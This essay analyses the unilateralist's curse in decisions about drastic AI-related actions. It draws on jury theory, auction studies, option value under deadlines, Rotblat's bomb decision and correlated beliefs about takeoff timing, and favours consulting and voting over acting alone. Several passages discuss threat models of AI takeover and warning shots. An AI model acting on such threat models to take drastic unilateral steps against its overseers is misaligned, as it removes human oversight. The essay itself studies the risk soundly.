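Someone who understands the unilateralist's curse might hope to correct for it privately, without outside restraints such as courts and treaties, as a careful bidder allows for the winner's curse at an auction. The most alarming figures in the standard model, such as the 96.8% chance that at least one of twenty people takes a harmful step, assume naive actors, who act whenever their own estimate of the step's value is above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* accepts the arithmetic but objects that people often forget this assumption and treat the curse as a problem for any group of well-meaning actors. If careful thought were enough, an AI developer who knew about the curse would not need to consult or defer to anyone.

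### Reasoning as if one's own choice decides

The post's model works like Bostrom and colleagues' example of the green and red lights, with half of all steps good and half harmful. Each of N people receives a favourable or unfavourable signal, which is independently correct with probability *p*. Nobody knows what the others have seen or decided.

A person's choice matters only if all the others hold back. Someone with a favourable signal should therefore ask how good the step would be in that case, even though she can't tell whether the others will hold back. In game theorists' terms, she should reason as if her choice were decisive.

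Suppose first that everyone simply follows their own signal. The others would then all hold back only if all their signals were unfavourable. The chance that the step is good, given her one favourable signal and their N − 1 unfavourable ones, is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᴺ⁻²)

With three or more people, this probability is always below 50%. With 15 people and signals that are 75% accurate, it is about one in 1.6 million. She should therefore hold back despite her favourable signal. So everyone following their own signal is not an equilibrium, because she can do better by changing only her own strategy.

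Never acting isn't an equilibrium either. If everyone held back regardless of their signals, she could learn nothing from the others' restraint. Her own favourable signal would be her only evidence, and the step would have a 75% chance of being good, so she should act. But the others can reason in the same way, which makes their restraint informative again. The conclusion keeps reversing until each person acts on a favourable signal only some of the time.

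The post takes this reasoning from research on juries. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. One juror can block a conviction alone, just as one unilateralist can end a group's restraint. A juror's vote therefore matters only if all the others vote to convict, which suggests that they have seen evidence of guilt. Someone whose own evidence points to innocence may then reasonably vote to convict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that a unanimity rule can cause high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, although people often assume that it protects the innocent while letting more guilty people go. They also showed that a larger jury may convict innocent people more often than a smaller one.

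### Acting only some of the time

How often should a person with a favourable signal act? Write *q* for the bar, the chance of benefit above which people want the step to happen. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* derives an equilibrium in which people with unfavourable signals hold back, and people with favourable ones act with probability

s = (R − 1) / (p(1 + R) − 1), where R = [(1 − q)p / (q(1 − p))]^(1/(N − 1))

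If the result is above 1, they always act, and if it is below 0, they never do.

The post's example has 15 people, signals that are 75% accurate, and a bar of 0.5, meaning each person wants the step if it is more likely to be good than harmful. The expression in square brackets is then 3, its fourteenth root is about 1.082, and *s* is about 15%.

Randomising makes sense here, though it never helps a person deciding alone, because it changes what other people's restraint implies about the step. When people act on only 15% of favourable signals, each person is only 1.08 times as likely to hold back when the step is harmful as when it is good. But fourteen people all holding back make harm three times as likely, which cancels the favourable signal that made benefit three times as likely. The odds are therefore even in the decisive case, where everyone else holds back, so nobody has a reason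 to act more or less often. Real evidence usually comes in degrees, and then people don't need to randomise, because the raised bar in the normal model has the same effect by limiting action to the strongest estimates.

The rest of the figures follow from putting the example's values into the model. A harmful step goes ahead if at least one person has a misleading signal and acts on it, which has the probability

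1 − [1 − (1 − p)s]ᴺ

The group of 15 careful people takes the step by mistake about 43% of the time, compared with 98.7% for 15 naive people, so careful reasoning prevents more than half of these mistakes. It also stops the danger from growing with the size of the group. The chance of a mistake is 43.3% with five careful people and 42.6% with 15, and it never falls below 42.3%, however large the group.

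The careful group still takes 43% of harmful steps, and it misses 18% of good ones, which naive people would almost never miss. If good and harmful steps are equally common, the group gets about 30% of its decisions wrong, even though all 15 members have mastered the theory. Any one of them deciding alone would get only 25% wrong. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that the curse is lifted when rational people agree in their estimates, but the post suggests that this may be too optimistic.

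Slight overconfidence, which people won't notice in themselves, also upsets the equilibrium and undoes much of what the reasoning achieves. Suppose each of the 15 thinks that their own signals are 80% accurate and everyone else's 75%, and expects the others to follow the formula. Each will put the chance of benefit in the decisive case at 57%, and so will act on every favourable signal. If everyone's signals are in fact 75% accurate, the chance that a harmful step goes ahead returns to 98.7%. The effect would be more gradual if people had graded evidence, but in the same direction.

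### When failing to act looks nine times worse

Setting the bar at 0.5 means treating missing a good step and taking a harmful one as equally bad. Someone who expects an imminent takeoff may think that missing a good step would be nine times worse, since there will be no second chance. That person should want the step whenever its chance of being good is above one in ten, which is a bar of 0.1.

If all 15 people think this and follow the formula, each acts on about 38% of favourable signals. A harmful step then goes ahead about 78% of the time, and the group misses fewer than 1% of good steps.

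Whether this is reasonable depends on whether they are right about the stakes. Suppose there are a hundred harmful steps and a hundred good ones. Lowering the bar from 0.5 to 0.1 lets through 35 more harmful steps and 17 more good ones. This is clearly worthwhile if each good step really matters nine times as much as each harmful one. But if takeoff is decades away, and missing a good step is only as bad as taking a harmful one, lowering the bar is clearly an error. They would not discover this error by reasoning about decisive cases, because that reasoning corrects for what other people may have seen and takes the stakes as given.

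The example also assumes that half of all such steps are good, which seems generous for drastic action. Suppose that only one in ten is. With a bar of 0.1, the low chance of success and the high stakes cancel exactly, and people should again act on about 15% of favourable signals. With a bar of 0.5, they should never act. So someone who believes that inaction would be catastrophic still needs some reason to think that steps like this one often work.

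When evidence is very weak and the bar for acting is low, a group can do best to act without looking at the evidence. The post mentions three people with a bar of 0.1 whose signals are only 60% accurate. Even if all three signals were unfavourable, the chance of benefit would be about 23%, still above the bar. Much of the evidence about what a pivotal act or a leak would achieve is probably no better than this.

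So far everyone has agreed about the stakes, but real groups don't. Suppose that fourteen people have a bar of 0.5 and follow the formula, and that the fifteenth, unknown to them, is more worried about inaction. If her bar is 0.2, she should act on every favourable signal, which raises the chance of a harmful step from 43% to 55%. If her bar is below 0.1, she should act even when her own signal is unfavourable, so the step is certain to happen whatever the others decide. She has made no mistake in reasoning about the others, and she may judge the evidence as well as they do.

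### Why a vote does better

A careful person acting alone can only guess what signals the others received, so the group can make mistakes that a vote would prevent. If 14 of the 15 signals are favourable, the step is almost certainly good, but there is still an 11% chance that nobody takes it. If only one signal is favourable, the step is almost certainly harmful, but there is a 15% chance that the person who received it will go ahead.

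Voters don't need to reason strategically here either. Under majority rule, one person's vote decides the result only if the other fourteen are split seven to seven. An even split is no evidence either way, so each person can vote according to their own signal. Under a rule that lets anyone act, one person's choice matters only if the other fourteen have all declined to act, so careful people have to discount their own signal.

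For 15 people with signals that are 75% accurate, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Bar | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person follows their own signal | Any | 98.7% | Less than one in a billion |
| Each reasons as if their choice were decisive | 0.5 | 43% | 18% |
| Each reasons as if their choice were decisive | 0.1 | 78% | 0.7% |
| Vote, with 8 of 15 needed to go ahead | 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
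| Vote, with 7 of 15 needed to go ahead | 0.1 | 5.7% | 0.4% |

In the last row, the group thinks missing a good step is nine times worse than taking a bad one, yet its best voting rule requires only one vote fewer than an ordinary majority. With six favourable signals and nine unfavourable ones, the chance that the step is good is below 4%, which is too low even for a bar of 0.1. People who disagree widely about the stakes would therefore disagree about what to do only when exactly seven signals were favourable, which happens less than 3% of the time. Most of the disagreement between those who expect an imminent takeoff and those who don't would disappear if they could see each other's evidence about the step.

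An ordinary majority vote should also appeal to the most worried members of the group. Compared with 15 people who each act alone at a threshold of 0.1, a majority vote misses a few more good steps but takes far fewer harmful ones. Even if missing a good step is nine times worse than taking a harmful one, the total harm from the vote's mistakes is only about a fifth as large. This assumes that there is time to vote and that people's errors are independent. Neither assumption is safe for people who expect takeoff within months and have read the same forecasts.

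### Whether people reason this way

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* gives a more hopeful account of people's ability to reason this way than Bostrom and colleagues do, citing one laboratory study and one from the oil industry.

In the laboratory study, published in 2000, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the jury theory on groups of three or six people. Each person saw some private evidence and voted on a question structured like a verdict. Some groups needed a majority for the equivalent of a conviction and others needed unanimity, and some could confer before voting. Under the unanimity rule, many people voted to convict although their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But unanimous juries made fewer wrongful convictions than majority juries, whereas the theory predicts more.

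The first result is encouraging, because voting to convict against one's own evidence corresponds to holding back despite a favourable signal. People can evidently make some allowance for their choice being decisive without doing any algebra, but in Lewis and colleagues' experiments on the curse itself, they did not make enough.

The oil study, *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003), covers 1,260 tracts of seabed off Texas and Louisiana that attracted bids in US government auctions between 1954 and 1970. Nobody had drilled in these areas. Companies could pay for seismic surveys but couldn't drill test wells, so they had similar information, though they often interpreted it very differently. On average, the second-highest bid was about 56% of the highest.

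The economists had production records up to 1991, so they could compare the bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth. They concentrated on the twelve companies and consortia that bid most often. They compared all the tracts on which a company had bid a given amount with those it won at that price. The tracts it won were worth less, by an average of $2.7 million (in 1982 dollars) where there were six or fewer likely bidders and $6.1 million where there were more. A company that ignored this difference would have lost money on the most contested tracts.

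Most of the large companies did not ignore it. Their average profit was about the same on both kinds of tract, and on the more contested ones they typically bid around a third of what the tracts they won were worth. Given the same evidence, they seem to have bid somewhat less when they had more rivals, whereas the bidders in Kagel and Levin's experiments bid more aggressively. Hendricks and colleagues also tested a model in which companies ignored what winning implies, and rejected it for both kinds of tract.

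The companies still seem to have overestimated the more expensive tracts when they had few rivals. The study may also slightly overstate their skill, since oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s and may have led to more production than anyone had expected at the time of the auctions. Even so, it is good evidence that organisations can learn to correct for this kind of error without talking to one another.

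The oil companies' example is weaker evidence about drastic action, because people considering it lack the companies' long practice. The companies also employed scouts to find out which rivals were surveying an area, and they eventually learned what was in each tract they drilled.

Even with all these advantages, one large company, Texaco, failed. It made more than a hundred bids, and at every price level it offered more than the tracts it bid on were worth on average, even before allowing for the fact that winning suggests a bidder has overestimated a tract's value. Texaco's rivals could protect themselves by bidding sensibly, but in a unilateralist situation careful people are still exposed to the mistakes of others. If five of the 15 people in the earlier example were naive and the other ten followed the formula for a bar of 0.5, a harmful step would go ahead 84% of the time.

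## What a deadline does to the value of waiting

In the models so far, an actor must either act now or give up the step for good. Waiting is a third option, and economists have worked out its value and how a deadline reduces it.

### Why an irreversible step has to beat waiting

The idea that waiting has value comes from disputes over land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, likewise concluded that uncertainty calls for more caution about activities that do lasting environmental damage.

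Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the argument in its simplest form. A planner can develop a piece of land now, later or never, and development is permanent. Nobody yet knows whether the land will be worth more developed or wild, but everyone will know by the next period. If the planner leaves it alone for now, she can then choose whichever use has turned out better. The benefit of choosing later with better information is

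E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Here D and P are the future values of the developed and the preserved land, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. The benefit can't be negative, because someone who learns the truth is free to ignore it, and it is positive whenever the information might change the decision. Economists call this benefit option value. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, left it out by working only with averages. He also stresses that waiting has value only if the decision-maker expects to learn something from it.

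Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in a 1994 book. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year, and building only if the price has risen, is worth $386. A firm that only compares building now with never building will build now and be $86 worse off on average.

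Pindyck adds that irreversibility matters less when there is little time to delay, for instance because a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. In a small extension of his example, a competitor has a 10% chance of taking the market during the year. Waiting is then worth $348, still more than building now. If that chance exceeds about 22%, the firm should build immediately.

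The $86 is a net figure. Knowing next year's price is worth about $114 to a firm that has waited, and the year's delay costs it about $27 (the figures are rounded). Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that the environmental version of option value measures what the information is worth (here $114), while the business version subtracts the cost of delay (leaving $86). Fisher had thought the two versions were equivalent. Arguments for haste in AI concern both the loss from delay and the value of information, since a deadline increases the first and a takeoff that came without warning would leave less to learn.

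### How a deadline lowers the bar

Someone who thinks takeoff is imminent usually expects a worse outcome if nobody acts, so a step that would actually reduce the danger looks better to them. This effect is easy to overstate. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that people deciding when to spend resources on AI should weigh both how likely each takeoff date is and how much they could achieve in each case. Suppose a leak would be worth +1 if takeoff came this year and −1 if it came later. Someone who gives this year a 75% chance will value the leak at +0.5, while someone who gives it 25% will value it at −0.5.

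Believing that takeoff is imminent also makes waiting look useless, so a person may become more willing to act even if their assessment of the step itself hasn't changed. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that a firm should commit to an investment only when deferring would cost more than the information it expects to gain is worth. A simple model applies this rule to a unilateralist.

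Suppose that a person's best estimate of a step's value is μ, and that the truth is normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. Waiting a year would reveal the truth. But there is a probability *h*, the closing chance, that takeoff arrives during the year and ends the opportunity. Acting now is worth μ on average. If she waits and the opportunity survives, she will take the step only if it has turned out to be good, which is worth μΦ(μ) + φ(μ) on average. Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(μ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below μ. She should therefore act now only if

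μ > (1 − h)(μΦ(μ) + φ(μ))

If she estimates the step's value at +0.5, waiting would be worth 0.70 with no risk of losing the opportunity. With a 10% chance that the opportunity will close while she waits, waiting is worth 0.63, so she should still wait even though she thinks the step is good. With a 50% chance, waiting is worth only 0.35, so she should act.

The table shows the bar for several closing chances, and how often people who use that bar would take a harmful step, with a true value of −1, before the year ends. Their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and they do not adjust for one another.

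| Closing chance within a year | Bar for acting now | Chance that one person acts | Chance that at least one of five acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.72 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 3% | 14% |
| 25% | 0.55 | 6% | 27% |
| 50% | 0.28 | 10% | 41% |
| 90% | 0.04 | 15% | 55% |
| 100% | 0 | 16% | 58% |

The bottom row shows the curse as Bostrom and colleagues calculated it, for people who act on any estimate above zero. Ordinary patience removes most of the risk. When the closing chance is 10%, the risk from five people falls from 58% to 14%, even though none of them has heard of the curse or considered the others. They lose little by being cautious, because five people with a bar of 0.90 would still take a step worth +1 about 98% of the time in the first year. People who come to believe takeoff is near lose this protection without becoming more reckless or less well-meaning.

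The two effects of the belief reinforce each other. Suppose five people mistakenly expect inaction to turn out so badly that each of their estimates rises by 0.5. If the chance of the window closing is 10%, this error raises the risk of the harmful step from 14% to 34%. If the chance of closing is 90% instead, the risk is 55% without the error and 82% with it.

The model does not adjust each person's estimate for how often drastic steps do harm. If most do, as seems likely, every bar in the table should be higher. The model also leaves out the other reason for a high bar, that everyone else's restraint is evidence against the step. This reason applies however little time is left, so even someone who is sure that the opportunity will vanish tonight should ask why nobody else has taken it.

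### Who moves first

People disagree about the deadline as well as about the value of the step. Suppose the true chance that the opportunity closes is 50%, but half of those able to act put it at 10% and the other half at 90%, so their average estimate is correct. Someone who puts it at 10% will take a step worth −1 only if they overestimate its value by at least 1.90, while someone who puts it at 90% will take it if they overestimate by at least 1.04. About 84% of those who take the harmful step therefore come from the half that overestimates the chance of closing.

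The person who acts is therefore selected both for optimism about the step and for certainty about the deadline. Bostrom and colleagues' model includes only the first. Someone who corrects for optimism by asking whether her estimate is the highest can still be the only one in the group convinced that no time is left.

Disagreement about the deadline doesn't always make a mistake more likely. In this example, the chance that at least one of five people takes the harmful step is 37%, slightly lower than the 41% it would be if they all knew the true closing chance. But a single hurried person in a patient group clearly makes a mistake more likely. If the true closing chance is 10% and four of the five people know this, but the fifth thinks it is 90%, the chance of a mistake rises from 14% to 24%.

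A person in more of a hurry than equally well-informed colleagues has a reason to doubt the deadline, however reliable takeoff forecasts are in general. That doubt is hard to act on, because a strong sense of urgency makes checking with others feel like a waste of the little time left.

### What there is to learn by waiting

People in a hurry can reply that the model greatly overstates the value of waiting, because a year's delay will not reveal the truth about a sudden takeoff. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." It argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and study. Any earlier disaster would probably involve a much weaker system, and AI companies could blame it on bad users or on the AI not being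 clever enough. NASA could learn from the fatal Apollo 1 fire because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, but nobody understands the inside of an AI model that well.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) finds it quite plausible that no warning will produce an adequate response. A useful warning would have to come before it was too late to respond, and people would have to notice it, blame AI for it and want to restrain AI as a result. A pandemic created with AI's help would certainly get attention, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved, and governments might be too busy with the sick to do anything about AI, whose development would continue. Cyberattacks would be easier to trace to AI, but they may worsen so gradually that people get used to them, and companies will offer more AI as the defence.

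If a year of waiting would typically shift a person's estimate by only half as much as assumed in the table, every bar halves. At a closing chance of 10%, the bar falls from 0.90 to 0.45, and the chance that one of five people takes the harmful step rises from 14% to 32%. If waiting would teach nothing, the bar is zero even when there is plenty of time. The possibility that waiting would teach little is the strongest argument of those who want to act soon, because it doesn't depend on their being right about the date of takeoff.

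Even if no better evidence is coming, a particular step is worth taking only if it can be expected to do more good than harm, and the lack of further evidence is no reason to think it will. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from this lack of future evidence that governments should prepare and stop AI development now, without waiting for an alarm. Campaigners for such a policy give up little by starting early because they can change course if they turn out to be wrong, whereas an engineer who leaks a training method can't take it back.

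The argument also concerns evidence about when takeoff will come and how dangerous it will be, but much of what a unilateralist needs to know is more ordinary. The engineer considering whether to publish a dangerous flaw needs to know whether rival companies have already found it, whether a regulator would act on a private report, and whether her colleagues have seen a problem that she has missed. A few phone calls might answer these questions, and the answers are just as useful if takeoff will come without warning.

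For AI companies, waiting may be most valuable very late in development. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models when to launch a superintelligence, considering only the interests of people alive today. He agrees with those in a hurry that when safety work makes little progress, waiting usually achieves little and it is better to launch sooner. But he expects safety work to progress fastest in the weeks or months after developers have the finished system and can test it directly, so in many of his scenarios the best plan includes a short pause at that point. When the system's safety is uncertain, he recommends launching early if the tests go well and waiting longer if they don't, rather than fixing a date in advance.

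Bostrom's model has a single decision-maker. If several developers each relied on their own test results, the one with the most reassuring results would end the pause for everyone. The developers would then create the deadline themselves, since each would know that a rival might launch first.

### What a week costs

Whether a short delay is acceptable depends on how the chance of losing the opportunity to act is spread over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains the arithmetic for a different risk, an irreversible loss of control over AI. It uses a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%, slightly less than 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

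The same method works for an opportunity that may close. A 50% chance of closing within a year corresponds to a total hazard of about 0.69, or 0.013 a week, so a week of consultation carries about a 1.3% chance of losing the opportunity. If the chance of closing within a year is 90%, the chance of losing it in a week is 4.3%. For someone who expects takeoff in eight months on average, with the same hazard every week, it is 2.8%.

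The possible gain from voting is much larger. A majority vote more than doubles what five naive people gain per step, from 0.21 to 0.47, so it would still be better if the delay destroyed half of their opportunities. Even if each opportunity had a 90% chance of closing within a year, it would take three and a half months to lose half of them. The comparison overstates the benefit of voting because it assumes that the five make independent errors, but even for people in a hurry, a week's consultation would be worthwhile unless they shared nearly all their mistakes.

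A belief in imminent takeoff can justify not waiting a year without justifying not waiting a week. People easily move from the first conclusion to the second because "there is no time" seems to support both. An engineer who expects takeoff in eight months has time to ask four colleagues what they think, though perhaps not to wait for a new law.

This argument is strongest when the hazard is steady. If a rival is going to start a decisive training run on Monday, a week's delay loses the whole opportunity, and a state that expects to lose its chance to strike a rival first may reason in the same way. But if the date is known, waiting in any earlier week loses nothing, so the person could have consulted others before the last one. Short delays also add up. At 1.3% each, fifty-two one-week extensions lose half of the opportunity, so a consultation that never reaches a decision loses at least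 as much as waiting for a year.

Waiting also leaves some danger in place. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes the danger of having models of a given capability in the world from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause in development stops only the second. If a company deciding whether to begin a risky training run pauses for a week, the danger from existing models remains during that week, but it would also remain if the company started the run.

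### Rotblat's deadline

Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who at first kept quiet about the atomic bomb, faced a deadline of this kind. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says the idea of the bomb came to him in February 1939, when his experiments in Poland showed that splitting uranium atoms released neutrons that could split more of them. He tried to push the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction, but he worried that German scientists would have fewer scruples.

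He did ask for advice. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he went back to Poland from Liverpool in August and showed his calculations to his former professor, Ludwik Wertenstein. Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with them. He said the decision must be a matter for Rotblat's own conscience, but that he would not work on such a bomb himself. Rotblat returned to England on one of the last trains through Germany. War broke out two days after he reached Liverpool, and Poland soon fell.

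By his account, he then felt that "the immediate crisis should take precedence". The physics had not changed since February, but the likely result of doing nothing had, since a Germany that could crush Poland so quickly might win the war with a bomb. There also seemed to be less time left. He persuaded himself that Britain needed the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. He then had to wait for James Chadwick, the head of his laboratory, to return from fishing in Norway before he could propose the work. That delay made almost no difference, as nobody tested an atomic bomb until July 1945.

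When Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, at the beginning of 1944, he saw that the fear of a German bomb that had brought him there was "ungrounded". The Americans were putting enormous resources into the bomb and were still far from finishing it, so Germany, with a war on its own territory, was very unlikely to build one first. He stayed for most of the year anyway, in case the Germans had found a shortcut. Someone who fears a terrible enough outcome can keep believing in a deadline long after the evidence has turned against it, because even a small chance seems to justify carrying on. In October 1944 Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat left on Christmas Eve.

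The project continued after Rotblat's reason for joining it no longer applied. In his later memoir, excerpted in *Rotblat Account*, he says many colleagues had also joined mainly out of fear of Germany. Some stayed to see whether their calculations were right, some because the bomb might save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. Rotblat could withdraw from the project but could not undo what he had helped to start.

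He may still have been right to act in 1939. He had read a German article that mentioned military uses of fission, and nobody in Liverpool could have known how little would come of Germany's efforts. Britain's bomb also didn't depend on him alone, since Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls began similar work independently in Birmingham in 1940. Waiting would have taught him little, because the best early evidence about the deadline came from the experiments he began in Liverpool. They showed that a bomb was possible but would take a huge industrial effort. That finding could have suggested that a German bomb was years away, but it led the British to join the Americans, who had the industry to build a bomb.

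Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

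## How far the actors' beliefs are shared

The case for spending a week consulting colleagues depends on those colleagues making different mistakes. The standard calculation of the curse assumes that everyone's mistakes are independent. But people who worry about AI tend to read the same authors and work at the same few organisations, so they probably share some mistakes.

### What a shared error does

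One way to model this is to split each person's error into a part that the whole group has in common and a part that is the person's own:

dᵢ = √ρ · c + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ

Here *c* is the common part of the error and *eᵢ* is the person's own part. Both follow the standard normal distribution, so the total error is as large as before. ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. When ρ is 0 the errors have nothing in common, and when it is 1 everyone makes the same error.

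The table applies this to five naive people. The first two results are for a step worth −1. The gains assume that steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common.

| Correlation of errors | At least one person acts | A majority approves | Average gain if each acts alone | Average gain with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

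Sharing weakens the curse but also makes voting less useful. With fully shared errors, asking the other four is a waste of time.

A vote is still worth some delay when the actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the opportunity has a 90% chance of closing within a year, five people with independent errors could spend about four months on a vote and still do better than by acting separately. At a correlation of 0.5, they could spend about seven weeks.

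Adding more people from the same group makes the average estimate only a little more accurate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of five estimates is about as accurate as the average of 1.7 independent ones, and the average of a thousand is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones.

Agreement within such a group is therefore weak evidence. In the earlier example, a person estimates the value of a step at +1 and should therefore expect it to be worth +0.5. If four colleagues also estimate +1, she should raise her expectation to +0.83 if all five people's errors are independent, or to +0.63 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. If they share all their errors, she should leave it at +0.5.

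Shared errors weaken the evidence from disagreement less than the evidence from agreement. If the four colleagues all estimate −1 instead, she should lower her expectation to −0.5 with independent errors and to −0.38 with half-shared ones. An engineer therefore learns a lot when people who think much as she does advise against acting, but little when they approve.

The shared error considered so far was as likely to make the group too pessimistic as too optimistic. A shared bias is worse because it always shifts estimates in the same direction. If all five people overrate the harmful step by one unit, and their remaining errors are independent, somebody acts 97% of the time and a majority approves half the time, as with the five optimistic AI companies. Averaging the estimates doesn't help either, since the result is also above zero half the time. The members would not notice the bias, because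 their opinions would differ as much as those of an unbiased group.

A belief about takeoff could easily produce a shared bias, because five people who accept the same mistaken forecast of catastrophe will all overrate any step that might prevent it.

### How alike the beliefs are

The clearest figures come from Anthropic, which asked its own staff and the American public largely the same questions in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. At those rates, five randomly chosen staff members would all expect it 62% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for five random US adults.

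The two percentages are not perfectly comparable. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults took part. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers. Employees didn't have that option and could only skip a question. When the pollsters repeated the public survey in September, the 39% had risen to 44%, but neither this rise nor the difference in method comes close to closing the gap.

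Forecasters outside the companies expect much later dates, though for a more demanding milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, or about 20% overall.

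Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is far more worried. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto in November by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk at about 10% over the next year (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). His figure for three years was close to 50%, but only if the AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

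These are answers to different questions. An AI could make one great discovery and still be unable to do most office jobs. A takeover could come from a system that no company had ever put on sale, so it could happen before the panel's milestone. And Christiano estimated a risk that he wants companies to reduce, whereas the panel estimated a date. Even so, the definitions probably don't explain the whole gap between a 20% chance by 2039 and a near-even chance of takeover by 2029. These people also seem to expect different futures, and what people expect depends a good deal on where they work.

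### One opinion heard many times

Agreement can spread through conversation without anyone learning anything new. Suppose people announce in turn whether they expect takeoff soon. Each has private evidence that points the right way 75% of the time, and hears all the earlier announcements. If the first two people say "soon", the third should say "soon" as well, even if her own evidence points the other way, because theirs outweighs hers two to one. The fourth person then learns nothing from her announcement, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

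Economists call this an information cascade. If people go by their own evidence whenever the total evidence is evenly balanced, a large group will settle on the wrong answer about 10% of the time, and making it larger won't help. A majority vote among fifteen people who hadn't heard one another first would be wrong only 1.7% of the time.

The cascade can badly mislead an outsider, even though nobody in it has reasoned poorly. Only the first two of the fifteen people who say "soon" contributed any evidence, so the right odds are nine to one. An outsider who treats all fifteen as independent sources will put the odds at more than 14 million to one.

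Real discussions are messier, because people give reasons as well as conclusions. *A potential problem with group epistemics* nevertheless recommends some scepticism about beliefs that a group forms when it has little raw evidence and discusses at length how to interpret it. Its deliberately chosen example is artificial general intelligence.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who discuss AI risk online had worked out their own date for advanced AI, though many would give one if asked. They might all be adjusting to one another's dates as if these were independent, when everything they knew came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make them too confident, and small groups who talked mostly among themselves would converge for no good reason. He proposed that people say whose opinion they have adopted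 when they give a date.

Several replies suggested that the problem was more serious. One reader pointed out that people who think technical reasons persuaded them may have deferred to the person who gave those reasons. The reasons may also be one-sided, because someone who expects AI soon may not know the best counterarguments, or may not mention them. Another reader noticed reverse deference, where a community takes a disliked sceptic's doubts as grounds for expecting AI even sooner. Having examined the arguments oneself is therefore weaker evidence of independent judgment than it seems.

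In 2018, a third reader had tried to trace such a belief to its origin. More than a dozen people had told him or her that AI would soon pass a certain threshold, and most could say only that clever people they trusted thought so. A couple of those clever people had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The dozen opinions amounted to roughly one independent opinion, though it came from someone very well placed to know. AI passed the threshold about a year later.

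Professional forecasters are open to the same influence, and some admit it. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which takeoff happens during 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he recalls moving his median date from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly because he was spending time around people who expected AI sooner. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his own median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland was helping to develop. Their two forecasts are therefore not independent, though the argument may have been an excellent reason for the change.

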